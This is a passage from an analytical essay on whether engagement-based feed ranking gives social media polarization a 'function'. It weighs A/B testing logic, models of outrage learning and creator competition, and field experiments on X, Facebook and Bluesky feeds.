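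The result for the angry face resembles the case where rule C keeps its 2%, which suggests a by-product. The first "bad for the world" test resembles the case where rule C loses it, which is compatible with a function. Neither test, as reported, included anything like rule D, and the two concerned different kinds of post.

The study of 715 X users leaves the same question open. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that the researchers have also built a browser extension that re-ranks people's feeds by the values they state. If people randomly assigned to use it kept opening X as often as before, posts that offended their values were probably not what brought them back. If they opened X less often, the reason might be the absence of those posts or just a duller feed.

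### Design, tolerated harm and function

Suppose the company tests rule C, sees sessions fall and keeps rule B. A critic might object that this is no longer a matter of functions, since managers have knowingly accepted a harm because it pays. The objection has some merit. The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020) describes an internal presentation from 2016, which reported that extremist content was thriving in more than a third of large German political groups on Facebook and that the company's own algorithms were responsible for the groups' growth. Facebook therefore knew about the problem when it made its later decisions.

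But a company can tolerate a harm for two different reasons. A steel mill's owners tolerate its smoke, but they would lose nothing if it vanished at no cost. A bar owner may tolerate damage to customers' ears because painfully loud music stops them from talking, so they drink more. Rule B is like the mill if rule C keeps the 2%, and like the bar if rule C loses it. The managers might feel equally guilty in both cases, so their attitude doesn't tell us whether divisiveness has a function.

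The memos that Hagey and Horwitz describe show executives asking for comments, not for an angry feed. If they had wanted an angry feed and built one, their intentions would explain it. Instead, the anger came with the rule, and the rule stayed because of its results. That is a functional explanation unless one accepts Elster's strict conditions on intention and knowledge. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa say that a bulldog's squashed face has the function of pleasing people, even though breeders also know what they are doing.

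The objection succeeds in cases where test results did not determine the company's decision. After the American election of November 2020, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to Facebook's internal scores for the quality of news publishers. This made CNN and The New York Times more visible and partisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats less visible. Some employees wanted to keep this "nicer news feed", but Rosen said that the company had never planned to make the changes permanent. If so, Facebook withdrew them as planned, and their withdrawal is not evidence that the calmer feed drew less engagement.

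### Two test groups, one public

The functions described so far belong to ranking rules and their features. The same reasoning does not extend directly to a polarized public, because both groups in a product test belong to the same public. People under rule A argue with people under rule B, and both groups read posts by the same authors, vote in the same elections and watch the same news.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that we score hostility from 0 to 100, and a person's score is 40, plus half the percentage of divisive posts in their own feed, plus one and a half times the average percentage across the platform. During the test, half the users have each rule, so the platform average is 12%. People under rule A score 40 + 5 + 18 = 63, and people under rule B score 40 + 7 + 18 = 65. The measured difference is 2 points. But if everyone has rule A, the average is 10% and the score is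 60, and if everyone has rule B, the average is 14% and the score is 68. The launch therefore raises hostility by 8 points, four times the difference measured in the test.

The effect on engagement cancels out in the same way. If a more hostile atmosphere on the platform makes everybody open the app more often, it does so in both test groups. The measured effect of rule B includes whatever its own users do differently, even if they do it because their own feeds have made them angrier, but not the extra sessions that come from a polarized public. So even if polarization is excellent for business, an ordinary test can't select a rule for that reason.

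A longer test would help measure slow changes in individuals, but the two groups would still not have separate publics. Some experiments randomize units even smaller than a person. JOPR found a mechanism in X's code, currently set to zero, that can withhold a fixed share of post-viewer pairs. If it were turned on, the same person would be in the test for some posts and out of it for others. Outside researchers who measure hostility in field experiments also usually randomize individuals, so the problem isn't limited to companies.

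Google researchers Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz write in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) that most major recommender systems optimize what each user sees without considering how a recommendation to one person affects others. Few large platforms, if any, optimize jointly for all their users and creators. The researchers regard this as a failing because it reduces the value users get in the long run. The lack of joint optimization also means that the software, like the product tests, does not search for a profitable state of the whole public.

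A company could avoid the problem by giving whole countries different rules and comparing them after a year or two. Facebook reduced downstream MSI in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar, before deciding whether to do so elsewhere. If a company kept the rule from the more engaged country, and that country was more engaged because it was more polarized, the rule would have the function of polarizing people. But as with a long-run training policy, any function of the polarized public would be derived, because the company would copy the rule to other countries, not the public.

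### Could the market select a polarized platform?

Rival platforms have partly separate publics, and they compete for people's time and advertisers' money. If hostility kept people engaged, and platforms with hostile publics therefore outlasted calmer ones, polarization would have persisted because of its effect on engagement. On Garson's theory, that could be enough to give polarization a function. Competition between platforms is thus the best candidate for a process that selects polarized publics themselves.

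Competition between platforms is a poor candidate in practice for giving polarization a function. There are few large platforms, so chance can strongly affect which kind survives. If three of six platforms were polarized and three were calm, and three closed for reasons unrelated to polarization, most of the survivors would be polarized half the time, and all of them would be one time in twenty. Real platforms also differ in their owners, their technology, the age of their users and whether users' friends are there, any of which could matter more to survival than polarization does. And since many people use several platforms and live through the same elections, the platforms' publics may not differ much.

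Platforms do face market pressure. Facebook changed its ranking rule in 2018 partly because it feared losing users, and it stayed in business. A competitor can also copy a successful rule without any platform failing. Ranking rules can spread through an industry this way without one platform's public replacing another's, and those that spread because they attract users can have the function of attracting them.

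Companies imitate one another for other reasons too. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa cite research on organizations that adopt procedures because they look legitimate or someone powerful insists on them, not because they work better. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* describes an earlier release of X's code as partly an attempt to answer European regulators, who had just fined the company 120 million euros over transparency. Even if every platform published its code, that alone would not show that openness attracts users.

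The publishers who depended on Facebook formed a larger market, but even there the pattern is hard to interpret. Hagey and Horwitz report that in the first half of 2018, when the new rule took effect, traffic fell from the previous six months by 12% at ABC News, 13% at BuzzFeed, 46% at the right-wing site Breitbart and 53% at Topix, a site known for its local forums. Another company bought Topix the next year. If the rule simply rewarded divisiveness, Breitbart should have done better than ABC. Perhaps Facebook was also acting against misinformation, as Republicans say its executives told them that June, or perhaps Breitbart lost readers for unrelated reasons.

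Hostility could also be bad for a platform's survival. In a training video about the 2018 change, a Facebook employee warned that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them. If hostility does drive people away, a polarized platform may still succeed because its other attractions make up for it. Small online forums would provide a better test of whether hostility helps platforms survive than large platforms would, since many more of them open and close. Researchers would need to find forums that became hostile for reasons unrelated to their popularity, such as the loss of a moderator, and show that these forums lasted longer because the hostility kept members coming back.

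## Users and creators who learn what gets rewarded

People who post on a platform also test what gets rewarded, usually without meaning to. Someone might share a joke, a holiday photo and a denunciation of a politician. If the denunciation gets forty likes and the other two get three each, she is likely to denounce somebody again. Over some months, that style of posting can crowd out the others.

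On Garson's theory, this kind of trial and error can create a function, as it does when the caged animal learns to pull the lever. Outraged posts can therefore have the function of winning approval, even if the person who writes them would deny it. She may be angry because she sincerely believes the politician deserves her anger, but the likes help explain why she keeps posting about it.

### Does approval make people post more outrage?

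The best-known evidence comes from Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*. They collected 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Half of them had tweeted about the Senate hearings on Brett Kavanaugh, a Supreme Court nominee accused of sexual assault. The other half, who were less engaged in politics, had tweeted about the forcible removal of a passenger from an overbooked United Airlines plane. Software trained on 26,000 labelled tweets identified which of the 12.7 million expressed moral outrage, which the researchers defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral violation, together with a reaction such as blame or a wish to punish.

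When people's outraged tweets received twice as many likes and shares, they posted 2–3% more outrage on their next day of tweeting. The researchers adjusted for tweet volume, follower count and outrage posted in the past week. The effect was smaller among people with a longer history on Twitter, who may already have learned what their followers liked. Unusually high feedback predicted more outrage in both groups, but unusually low feedback predicted less only in the politically engaged group. The researchers suggest that people notice likes more readily than a lack of them.

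Since these are correlations, the researchers also ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants scrolled through twelve tweets from a new "network" and then chose thirty times between an outraged tweet and a neutral one to post, with an incentive to collect likes. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes. Among participants who had seen only neutral tweets beforehand, the odds of choosing outrage rose by about 10% with each choice. Those who had seen mostly outrage tended to choose it from the start, and their odds rose by only about 4%. In the second experiment, some participants got more likes for neutral tweets and learned to post those instead, so likes can discourage outrage as well as encourage it. But the participants' task was to collect likes, so the experiments don't measure how much people care about likes on a real platform.

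The twelve tweets matter because people also learn by imitation, which need not involve selection. A newcomer who posts outrage because everyone in her feed does hasn't yet compared it with other kinds of post. In the Twitter data, people in ideologically extreme networks posted more outrage than their own ideology would predict, and responded less to likes. Recent likes may therefore explain outrage least well in the networks where it is most common. The study measured what people wrote, not what they felt, so it cannot show that likes made anyone more hostile.

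Later work supports the idea that people learn from online rewards but complicates the account of hostility. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (2021) found that models of reward learning fitted people's behaviour in four large datasets. It also reported an experiment in which changing the rate of rewards changed how long people waited before posting. These findings concern how often people post and leave open whether they change what they post.

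Politicians seem to adapt their style to what gets likes. *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* (Markowitz and Taylor, 2025) describes research by Frimer and colleagues on more than 1.2 million tweets from members of the US government. Uncivil tweets got more likes than civil ones, and politicians whose uncivil tweets had done well went on to be more uncivil. In posts by members of Congress, each additional negative emotional word was also associated with 12–45% more shares, according to *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021).

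Whether upvotes predict more hate speech depends on the time span studied. Markowitz and Taylor analysed about 110 million messages from Parler, a lightly moderated network popular with American conservatives, and counted a message as hate speech if it contained any of 1,598 derogatory terms. When a hateful post got more upvotes than usual for its author, the author's next post was slightly less likely to be hateful. But more upvotes in one week predicted more hate in the next week's posts. Over periods of a month or longer, upvotes did not predict hate speech in an author's later posts. Perhaps authors often write their next post before most of the upvotes arrive, in which case the weekly result is the better test of learning. Even then, the lack of a relationship over longer periods would suggest that the learned habit is weak.

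In *How social responses to online hate messages affect hatefulness*, Yang, Lange and colleagues (2025) studied a thousand hateful posts on Gab, a similar network, and more than 1.2 million later posts by the same people. Likes and supportive replies were followed by less toxic posts in the short term, although we would expect more toxic posts if likes simply encouraged people to repeat what was rewarded. Because the study began with hateful posts, some of this drop may be a return to users' usual tone.

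A feed can also fill with hostility without anyone learning to be hostile. Rasmussen, Osmundsen and Petersen (2026), in *Political engagement and online political hostility among American X/Twitter users*, linked surveys to posts and found that hostile users tended to be more interested in politics and to know more about it. They also posted more often and had more followers. If such people were hostile before they joined, hostile posts would be common because these users post so often, and likes would explain little of the hostility.

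### Changing the reward

*Social media feedback and extreme opinion expression* (2023) points out that the large platforms usually show authors how many people liked a post but not how many disliked it. This could affect what authors learn to write. Suppose that out of a hundred readers, a harsh post pleases 30 and offends 50, while a mild post pleases 20 and offends 5. An author who sees only likes would conclude that the harsh post did better, 30 to 20, while an author who also sees dislikes and subtracts them would conclude that the mild post did better, 15 to −20.

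There is some evidence that people respond to the kind of feedback they get. *What happens when people get downvoted on Reddit* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which users who received downvotes later posted more, but in a softer tone. If downvotes worked only as punishment, these users should have posted less. In *From likes to trusts*, Ceylan and Wood (2026) had users mark posts they trusted. Accurate posts received more of these marks, and people who got this feedback increasingly shared accurate material, even when it was less interesting.

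A company can also change what people learn without changing the buttons. Brady and colleagues note that the ranking system determines how many people see a post, which affects how many likes it can get. A change to the ranking rule can therefore alter the habits of authors who have never heard of the rule. But what the company counts as engagement doesn't always reward the author. For example, fifty furious replies may count as engagement even if they badly upset the person who receives them.

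### Creators who compete for recommendations

People who make a living from their posts have a stronger reason to adjust them to engagement numbers. The simplest model of their situation comes from the economist Harold Hotelling, who in 1929 described shops competing for customers along a street. Suppose that 100 readers have political tastes spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the recommender system shows each reader the closest creator. Two creators start at 25 and 75, with 50 readers each. If the first moves to 65, everyone up to 70 is closer to her, so she has 70 readers. Her rival then does best by moving to just below 65. They keep overtaking each other until both reach 50, where neither can gain by moving. They now make the same content, and each has 50 readers again.

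The result depends on readers accepting whatever is closest. If they ignore anything more than 30 points from their own taste, two creators at 50 get only 30 readers each, and one who moves to 30 gets 40. The stable arrangement is now one creator at 30 and one at 70, again with 50 readers each. More creators can also mean more variety. With four creators, and readers who accept anything, one stable arrangement has two creators at 25 and two at 75, which would look like polarization even though the model includes no hostility between people.

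Lin, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence*, let users' tastes change as well. Their model represents each taste and each creator's style as an arrow of length 1. Two arrows agree fully if they point the same way and disagree fully if they point in opposite directions. At each step, the system recommends one creator to each user, and the user's arrow *u* changes in response to the creator's arrow *v*:

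new *u* = *u* + η f(*v*, *u*) *v*, rescaled to length 1

Here η sets how fast users change, and f is positive if the user likes the creator's work and negative if she doesn't. With η at 0.1 and f equal to the cosine of the angle between the arrows, a user who sees a creator 60 degrees away turns 2.4 degrees towards that creator. If the angle is 120 degrees, the user turns 2.4 degrees away from the creator. Creators follow a similar rule, moving towards users who like their work and away from users who don't.

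Lin and colleagues prove that if every creator always has at least a small fixed chance of reaching every user, then from almost any starting point, everyone eventually ends up in one cluster or in two opposite ones. The proof also assumes that users don't change too fast, that creators change slowly compared with users, and that anything a user likes or dislikes moves her by some minimum amount. Nearly all the simulations polarized even without that minimum.

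The two clusters last because both kinds of recommendation strengthen them. A user who sees her own side moves closer to it, and one who sees the other side moves away from it and so closer to her own. The researchers prove that from almost any starting point, some sequence of recommendations leads to the two clusters. Every recommendation has some chance of happening, so sooner or later the whole sequence will happen. If its chance were one in a thousand in each stretch of time, the chance that it never happened in 10,000 stretches would be about one in 22,000. But we can't tell from the proof how long a stretch is, and a real platform might change its rules many times before the clusters form.

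Creators can stay varied if the system recommends only the few who best match each user. With 50 creators and a limit of five per user, ten separate clusters can last forever because users in one cluster never see creators from another. In simulations with 50 creators and 100 users, the researchers measured how close creators' styles were to pointing in the same or opposite directions, with 1 meaning complete polarization. The score was 1.00 without a limit, 0.35 with a limit of five, and 0.27 with a limit of one, about the same as for randomly chosen styles. However, each user saw almost no variety. Giving users some traits that recommendations could not change also helped keep creators varied.

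Random recommendations even out the clicks in Friedman-style urns, but they do harm in Lin and colleagues' model. They expose all creators to much the same mix of users, so the creators move in similar directions. This difference is a good reason not to rely on either model alone. Lin and colleagues' model also assumes that creators move away from users who dislike them, but a creator on a platform that rewards angry replies might do better by seeking those users out.

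Creators responded to incentives of that kind after Facebook changed its ranking rule in 2018. Hagey and Horwitz report that publishers and political parties shifted their posts towards outrage. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new rule. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to make bad content or underperform. These accounts come from people with an interest in blaming Facebook, but the Polish team was admitting to its own behaviour and had little to gain by it.

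The recent evidence from X is more indirect. X's decision to label posts that solicit replies suggests that authors had learned to solicit them while replies carried so much weight. Researchers could test this better by following the same accounts before and after the reply weight changed in 2026, to see whether those that lost the most readers also changed their posts the most.

### From habits to a public

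Claims about function are easier to defend here than elsewhere in the engagement loop. People have several styles of posting, and time spent on one leaves less for the others. Brady and colleagues adjusted for how much people tweeted, so more outrage meant fewer tweets of other kinds. Creators also compete with one another for places in people's feeds. Likes or recommendations help determine which styles last.

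With an effect of 2–3%, most outrage has other causes, but Garson requires only that selection be part of the explanation. The function is also narrower than critics of platforms might want, because a habit that someone keeps for the likes has the function of winning approval, not of raising the company's engagement. If the likes stopped, the habit would lose that reinforcement even if the company still earned money from every post.

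The fact that these habits have functions doesn't mean that an outraged public has one. Similarly, drivers in a traffic jam brake to avoid hitting the car in front, which is the function of braking, but the jam itself has no function. The jam may last long after the original obstruction has gone, because stopped cars make the cars behind them stop, but Bedau's stick also keeps itself in place without having a function. Nor does the jam gain a function if someone selling drinks by the roadside profits from it. But if he learns to park his van in the road because sales rise when traffic slows, the van's position has the function of slowing traffic. A ranking rule can have a function in the same way.

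A pattern across a platform may not even have the effect that explains the individual habits behind it. Suppose 1,000 users share 10,000 likes a day, or ten each. The first user to turn outraged gets fifteen. Others copy her or find out for themselves, and once everyone is outraged, each is back to ten. Nobody wants to stop, because a calm user would now get fewer than ten. Each user's outrage persists because it wins likes that calm would not, but the users together still get the same 10,000 likes they got when they were calm. Similarly, Hotelling's two creators both end up at 50, and neither has gained any readers by becoming like the other.

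Even if outrage did increase total likes, the conclusion would be the same, because users compare their own posts and creators compare their results with their rivals', but nobody compares one whole public with another.

Wholes can have functions, as their parts can. Heart cells have functions and so does the heart, but the heart has its own history of selection, in which animals with better hearts left more offspring. Frédéric Bouchard, a philosopher of biology, has argued that the parts of an ecosystem have functions because they help it outlast other ecosystems. Garson suspects this is a mistake, because whole ecosystems don't obviously form populations. The same doubt applies to the publics of large platforms.

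## Polarization: what the models and field experiments show

Even if a polarized public has no function of its own, engagement might help explain why it stays polarized. This explanation requires both that ranking for engagement makes people more hostile to the other side and that their hostility increases engagement. Evidence for one of these claims does not support the other. A feed could turn people against their opponents without increasing their use of the platform. And a platform's most active users could be people who hated the other party before they joined and whom the feed has not made more hostile.

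### A model in which the most extreme readers steer the ranking

*Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) presents a model in which one setting of the ranking rule raises engagement and polarization together. People in the model want to know something uncertain, such as how much good a vaccine does. Each person starts with an opinion, and each article takes a position, somewhere on a line of possible answers. Both opinions and positions follow bell curves centred on the truth.

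A reader can tell from the headline which side of the middle an article is on, but not how far out it is. Most people prefer articles from their own side, and everybody is more likely to click on something near the top of the list. After reading an article, a person may like or share it, which the model calls highlighting. People highlight only articles within half a standard deviation of their own opinion, and many never highlight anything. In the simplest version, the chance that someone is the kind of person who highlights is

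p = 1 − exp(−½ (x/σ)²)

Here x is how far her opinion is from the middle, and σ is the standard deviation of everyone's opinions. The chance is 12% for someone half a standard deviation from the middle, 39% at one standard deviation and 86% at two.

The list puts the most popular articles first. A click adds 1 point to an article's popularity, and a click followed by a highlight adds 1 + η, where η is the weight the company gives to highlights. Suppose that 2% of the people who click on a moderate article highlight it, and 10% of those who click on an extreme article do. If η is 0, each click is worth 1 point for both articles. If η is 100, a click is worth an average of 3 points for the moderate article and 11 for the extreme one. The extreme article then moves up the list, and people of all opinions click on it more because it is higher.

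In the simulations, when η was raised from 0 to 100, the average positions of what the two sides read went from 1.8 apart to 2.8 apart. The average distance between what people read and the truth grew from 2.4 to 3.6. Engagement, measured as clicks plus highlights, also rose. Germano and colleagues prove that all three increase with η, assuming that an article's average rank improves linearly with its expected popularity.

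But the polarized reading produces only some of the extra engagement. Each person in the model clicks once, so engagement can rise only through highlights. It rises because people with extreme opinions more often find something they want to highlight. Moderates who see the same articles click on them but highlight nothing, so their more extreme reading adds nothing to engagement. In another version of the model, where people with extreme opinions were no more active than anyone else, a higher η still raised engagement but lowered polarization. A company that raised η to increase engagement would therefore increase polarization only if the most extreme users were also the most active.

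The model also holds everyone's opinions fixed. In the model, "polarization" means that the two sides read articles that are further apart, not that they come to dislike each other. The extreme opinions that drive the process are there from the start, so the model cannot show that engagement maintains them.

Germano and Gómez also helped to test a similar model on people. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 432 Americans chose from lists of ten articles about the same event, on topics such as immigration and vaccination. Participants were about 9% more likely to click an article than an equally appealing one just below it. About half the participants at either political extreme said they would like or share what they had read, compared with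 30–40% of moderates and centrists. This supports the model's main assumption that people with more extreme views engage more.

Another 1,534 people then used lists that changed after each visitor. Some lists counted only clicks and were the same for everyone. Others gave highlights a weight of 100 and kept separate rankings for the left, the centre and the right. With the separate rankings, people on the left and right clicked about 20% more often on extreme articles from their own side, and 15–20% less often on centrist ones. The experiment changed the weight and the personalization together, but in simulations personalization appeared to contribute more to the polarization. Everyone had to click on exactly one article per topic, so total clicks could not increase. D'Ignazi and colleagues did not measure whether anybody's opinions changed.

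Germano and colleagues used surveys from Italy and the United States as evidence from a real platform. After Facebook gave comments and shares more weight in 2018, people who got their political information online, particularly from Facebook, became more likely to hold extreme positions and more hostile to other parties than people who did not. Such evidence about a change to a whole platform at once is rare. But people choose whether to use Facebook, and the comparison would also reflect anything else that affected its users differently around 2018.

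### Does ranking make people more hostile?

The first large field experiments found no such effect. Around the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, changed what consenting users saw. Some users got posts in chronological order, while others saw no reshared posts, fewer posts from like-minded sources or no political advertisements. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization or other political attitudes.

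Germano and colleagues report that people with the ordinary algorithmic feed spent more time on Facebook and gave more likes than people with the chronological one. So Facebook's ranking increased engagement without making people detectably more hostile. But three months may have been too short for attitudes to change. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues also point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook made emergency changes to its ranking after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud, so the ordinary feed may have been milder than usual for part of the study.

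People do react to a ranked feed while they are reading it. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and colleagues asked 806 Twitter users in February 2023 about each of the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them and the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 38% in the chronological feed. The algorithm's tweets also left people feeling worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations. Opponents' tweets made up 16% of the political tweets the algorithm chose, compared with 11% in the chronological feed, so the algorithm did not cause this effect by hiding the other side. The study did not test whether the effect lasted.

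Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, directly changed how many hostile posts people saw. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model scored political posts for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as contempt for the other party and support for political violence. The researchers treated a post as hostile if it had at least four of them. After three days with ordinary feeds, the extension moved hostile posts far down some people's feeds and added them to other people's for a week. A control group for each treatment kept the ordinary feed.

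Participants then rated the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts rated it 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did, and those who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder. The similar size of the two effects is odd, because the first treatment cut exposure to hostile posts by 91% and the second raised it by only 23%. Both estimates are imprecise, and the true effect of either treatment could be close to zero. Still, the estimates are in opposite directions, as expected if seeing hostile posts makes people more hostile toward the other party.

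The Prosocial Ranking Challenge lasted much longer. Stray and colleagues gave 9,386 people a browser extension that worked on Facebook, Reddit and X, and ran it for six months around the 2024 election. A control group kept the platforms' own rankings, while everyone else got one of five alternatives:

- One moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
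- Another did the same and also moved down insults and outrage.
- A third replaced political posts with ones that broke party stereotypes, such as a conservative taking a liberal position.
- A fourth replaced them with posts that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable and engaging.
- The last added news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics.

Across all five, an index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, a very small amount. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Part of the narrowing came from people rating their own party lower, so it isn't directly comparable with the increased warmth toward opponents that Piccardi and colleagues measured. Adding news and ranking outrage lower had the largest effects, about 0.04 standard deviations each, but the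 differences among the five could be due to chance.

These two experiments deliberately changed how much hostile or constructive material people saw, so they don't show whether X's own algorithm makes people more hostile than a chronological feed would. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one feed or the other for seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching in either direction left a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization unchanged.

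This is hard to reconcile with the other results. In the study by Milli and colleagues, the share of political tweets expressing hostility was about a fifth higher in the algorithmic feed. Piccardi and colleagues increased hostile posts by about the same amount, and people's feelings cooled by 2.48 degrees in a week. The results may differ because their experiment added hostile posts that matched the reader's own politics, while the algorithm mixes in posts from both sides and a lot of entertainment. Or the effect of a week's exposure may be smaller than 2.48 degrees.

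Bluesky, a smaller network, lets outsiders build feeds, so researchers could design the algorithm themselves. William Brady, who also led the study of outrage on Twitter, and his colleagues assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that a feed ranked for engagement showed roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than a chronological one before the election, and nearly 80% more afterwards. Users of the engagement feed also came to think that people in their network were more hostile to the other party. Believing this could make users more hostile themselves, but it is not the same as being hostile.

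Ranking can also affect disagreement on issues. For *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2026), 500 people voted on 72 short posts about six topics. Another 1,000 people then gave their beliefs on those topics before and after reading three posts. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes the five ways the researchers chose the posts. Readers got random posts, the posts with the most votes of any kind, posts their own political side approved of, posts both sides approved of, or posts likely to make the group's beliefs more accurate.

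Posts approved by a reader's own side left people with the most polarized and least accurate beliefs, although readers found these posts insightful. Posts with the most votes of any kind did less damage, so here too personalization seems to matter more than engagement alone. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) adds that the effects varied considerably by topic and that the algorithms were highly simplified. The feed was also very short, with only three posts.

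Hostile posts probably make people more hostile, by a degree or two on a hundred-degree scale. The evidence that ranking for engagement has this effect is weaker, because the experiments comparing a platform's own algorithm with a chronological feed found no lasting effect on affective polarization.

### Does hostility bring in engagement?

Most research on this question examines hostile posts, which are easier to study than hostility between users. Germano and colleagues cite a field experiment in which reducing toxic content also reduced engagement. This is good evidence that toxic posts can hold people's attention, but it is not good evidence that a platform gains when its users hate one another.

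Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how often people visited X, how long they stayed or how much they posted, liked and reposted. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. If that is right, X could show its users as much political content with less hostility and lose little engagement.

Their null results are weak evidence, though. People shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of what they saw, compared with 4.96% in the control group. People shown more hostile posts liked 5.46%, compared with 4.48% in their control group. Both differences are in the direction a critic of platforms would expect, and neither is trivial, but each group had only a few hundred people, so the differences could be due to chance. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people with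 less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge had more participants, and its results varied by platform. With the alternative rankings, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. For someone who used all three, the net change would be about 15 seconds less a day. The organizers say in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that they don't know why the platforms differ.

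The drop in time spent on Facebook may have nothing to do with hostility. Participants reported slightly worse experiences with the alternative rankings, mainly when the extension added news or posts that broke stereotypes. Both often came from accounts they did not follow. People might find a feed full of strangers' posts less appealing even if the posts were friendly.

Brady's team also built a feed for Bluesky that reduced the influence of the most extreme and prolific users. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that people did not get bored and leave, and after the election they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. The engagement feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. Hardly anyone in the study engaged with the toxic posts, and Brady thinks that a small group produces most of them and most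 of the engagement with them. This fits the model of Germano and colleagues, but it counts against the claim that a polarized *public* sustains engagement, because if a small group does most of the sharing, the company doesn't need anyone else to be hostile.

Experiments with platforms' own algorithms provide stronger evidence here. On X, switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations over seven weeks. Gauthier and colleagues found no increase in users' hostility toward the other party, so growing hostility can't explain the higher engagement. The same is true of the extra time people spent on Facebook because of its algorithm in 2020. Existing hostility may still have made the feeds more engaging, but the algorithms raised engagement without increasing that hostility.

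Stray and colleagues mention experiments in which people who had become less polarized then liked and shared less polarizing content. That would help sustain a loop, since hostile people would pass on the posts that make others hostile. But it doesn't show that less polarized people use a platform less, because they may share something else instead.

Hostility could also spread through mistaken ideas about what is normal. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* describes four experiments with 7,295 people on a simulated platform. Ranking for engagement filled feeds with moral and emotional political posts that favoured the reader's own side. Participants then overestimated how normal such posts were, and this was linked to a greater intention to write them. On Bluesky, however, people with the engagement feed did not change how they posted, and they thought their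 network was less tolerant of toxic posts than it was. Brady suggests these users had seen toxic posts draw angry objections. Real users may therefore learn from the objections as well as the posts, which would make hostility less likely to spread in this way.

A better test would change people's hostility without changing how their feeds are ranked. According to the organizers of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, brief exercises such as a quiz or a conversation reduce hostility by an average of 5.4 degrees, though the effect wears off. Researchers could give such an exercise to a random half of a large group of X users and record how much everyone used X over the next few days. If the half given the exercise used X less than the other half, that would indicate that hostility had been sustaining some of their engagement. A duller selection of posts could not explain the result, because the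 ranking rule would be the same for both halves.

### What follows if a calmer feed keeps people just as long

On X, the alternative rankings reduced hostility while people spent more time there. The hostility therefore looks like a by-product, since people did not use X less when some of it was removed. The same reasoning suggests that X could have been calmer all along without losing users. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms may not yet have found the best combinations of profit and social benefit.

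But something else may have taken over the hostile posts' function. Someone who donates a kidney stays healthy because the other kidney does more, which doesn't mean the donated one was useless. Similarly, suppose hostile posts keep a person on X for two minutes a day, and the news stories that replace them also keep her there for two minutes. Her total time stays the same, even though the hostile posts had been holding her attention. To find out what they contributed, researchers would have to replace them with posts of average appeal, as in the earlier comparison of invented ranking rules. Piccardi and colleagues came closer to this by moving hostile posts down and letting the next posts in line move up, but X had already picked those next posts for their predicted engagement.

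A function also depends on which alternatives something was actually selected over. If biologists found a coat pattern that kept flies off as well as stripes do, zebras' stripes would still have the function of keeping flies off, because they were selected over plain coats. Similarly, a company may once have kept a ranking rule that favoured hostile posts because it raised engagement more than a duller rule did. The tendency to show hostile posts would then have the function of raising engagement, even if researchers later designed a friendly feed that raised it just as much. The recent experiments show what platforms could do now, so they are more useful for changing platforms than for explaining why they became as they are.

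The effects may also be too small for these experiments to find. Suppose that ten extra degrees of hostility made people spend 5% more time on X. Participants in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues averaged 44 minutes a day, so a fall of two degrees would reduce that by 1%, or about 26 seconds. A study with a few hundred people in each group could not detect such a change, but a company with millions of users could, and it might choose a ranking rule because of an effect that no outside researcher has measured.

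### Opinions that outlast the algorithm

The results from X raise another problem for the functional explanation. Switching the algorithm on made people's opinions more conservative, but switching it off did not move opinions back. If engagement ranking were needed to maintain those opinions, they should have started to fade after it was switched off.

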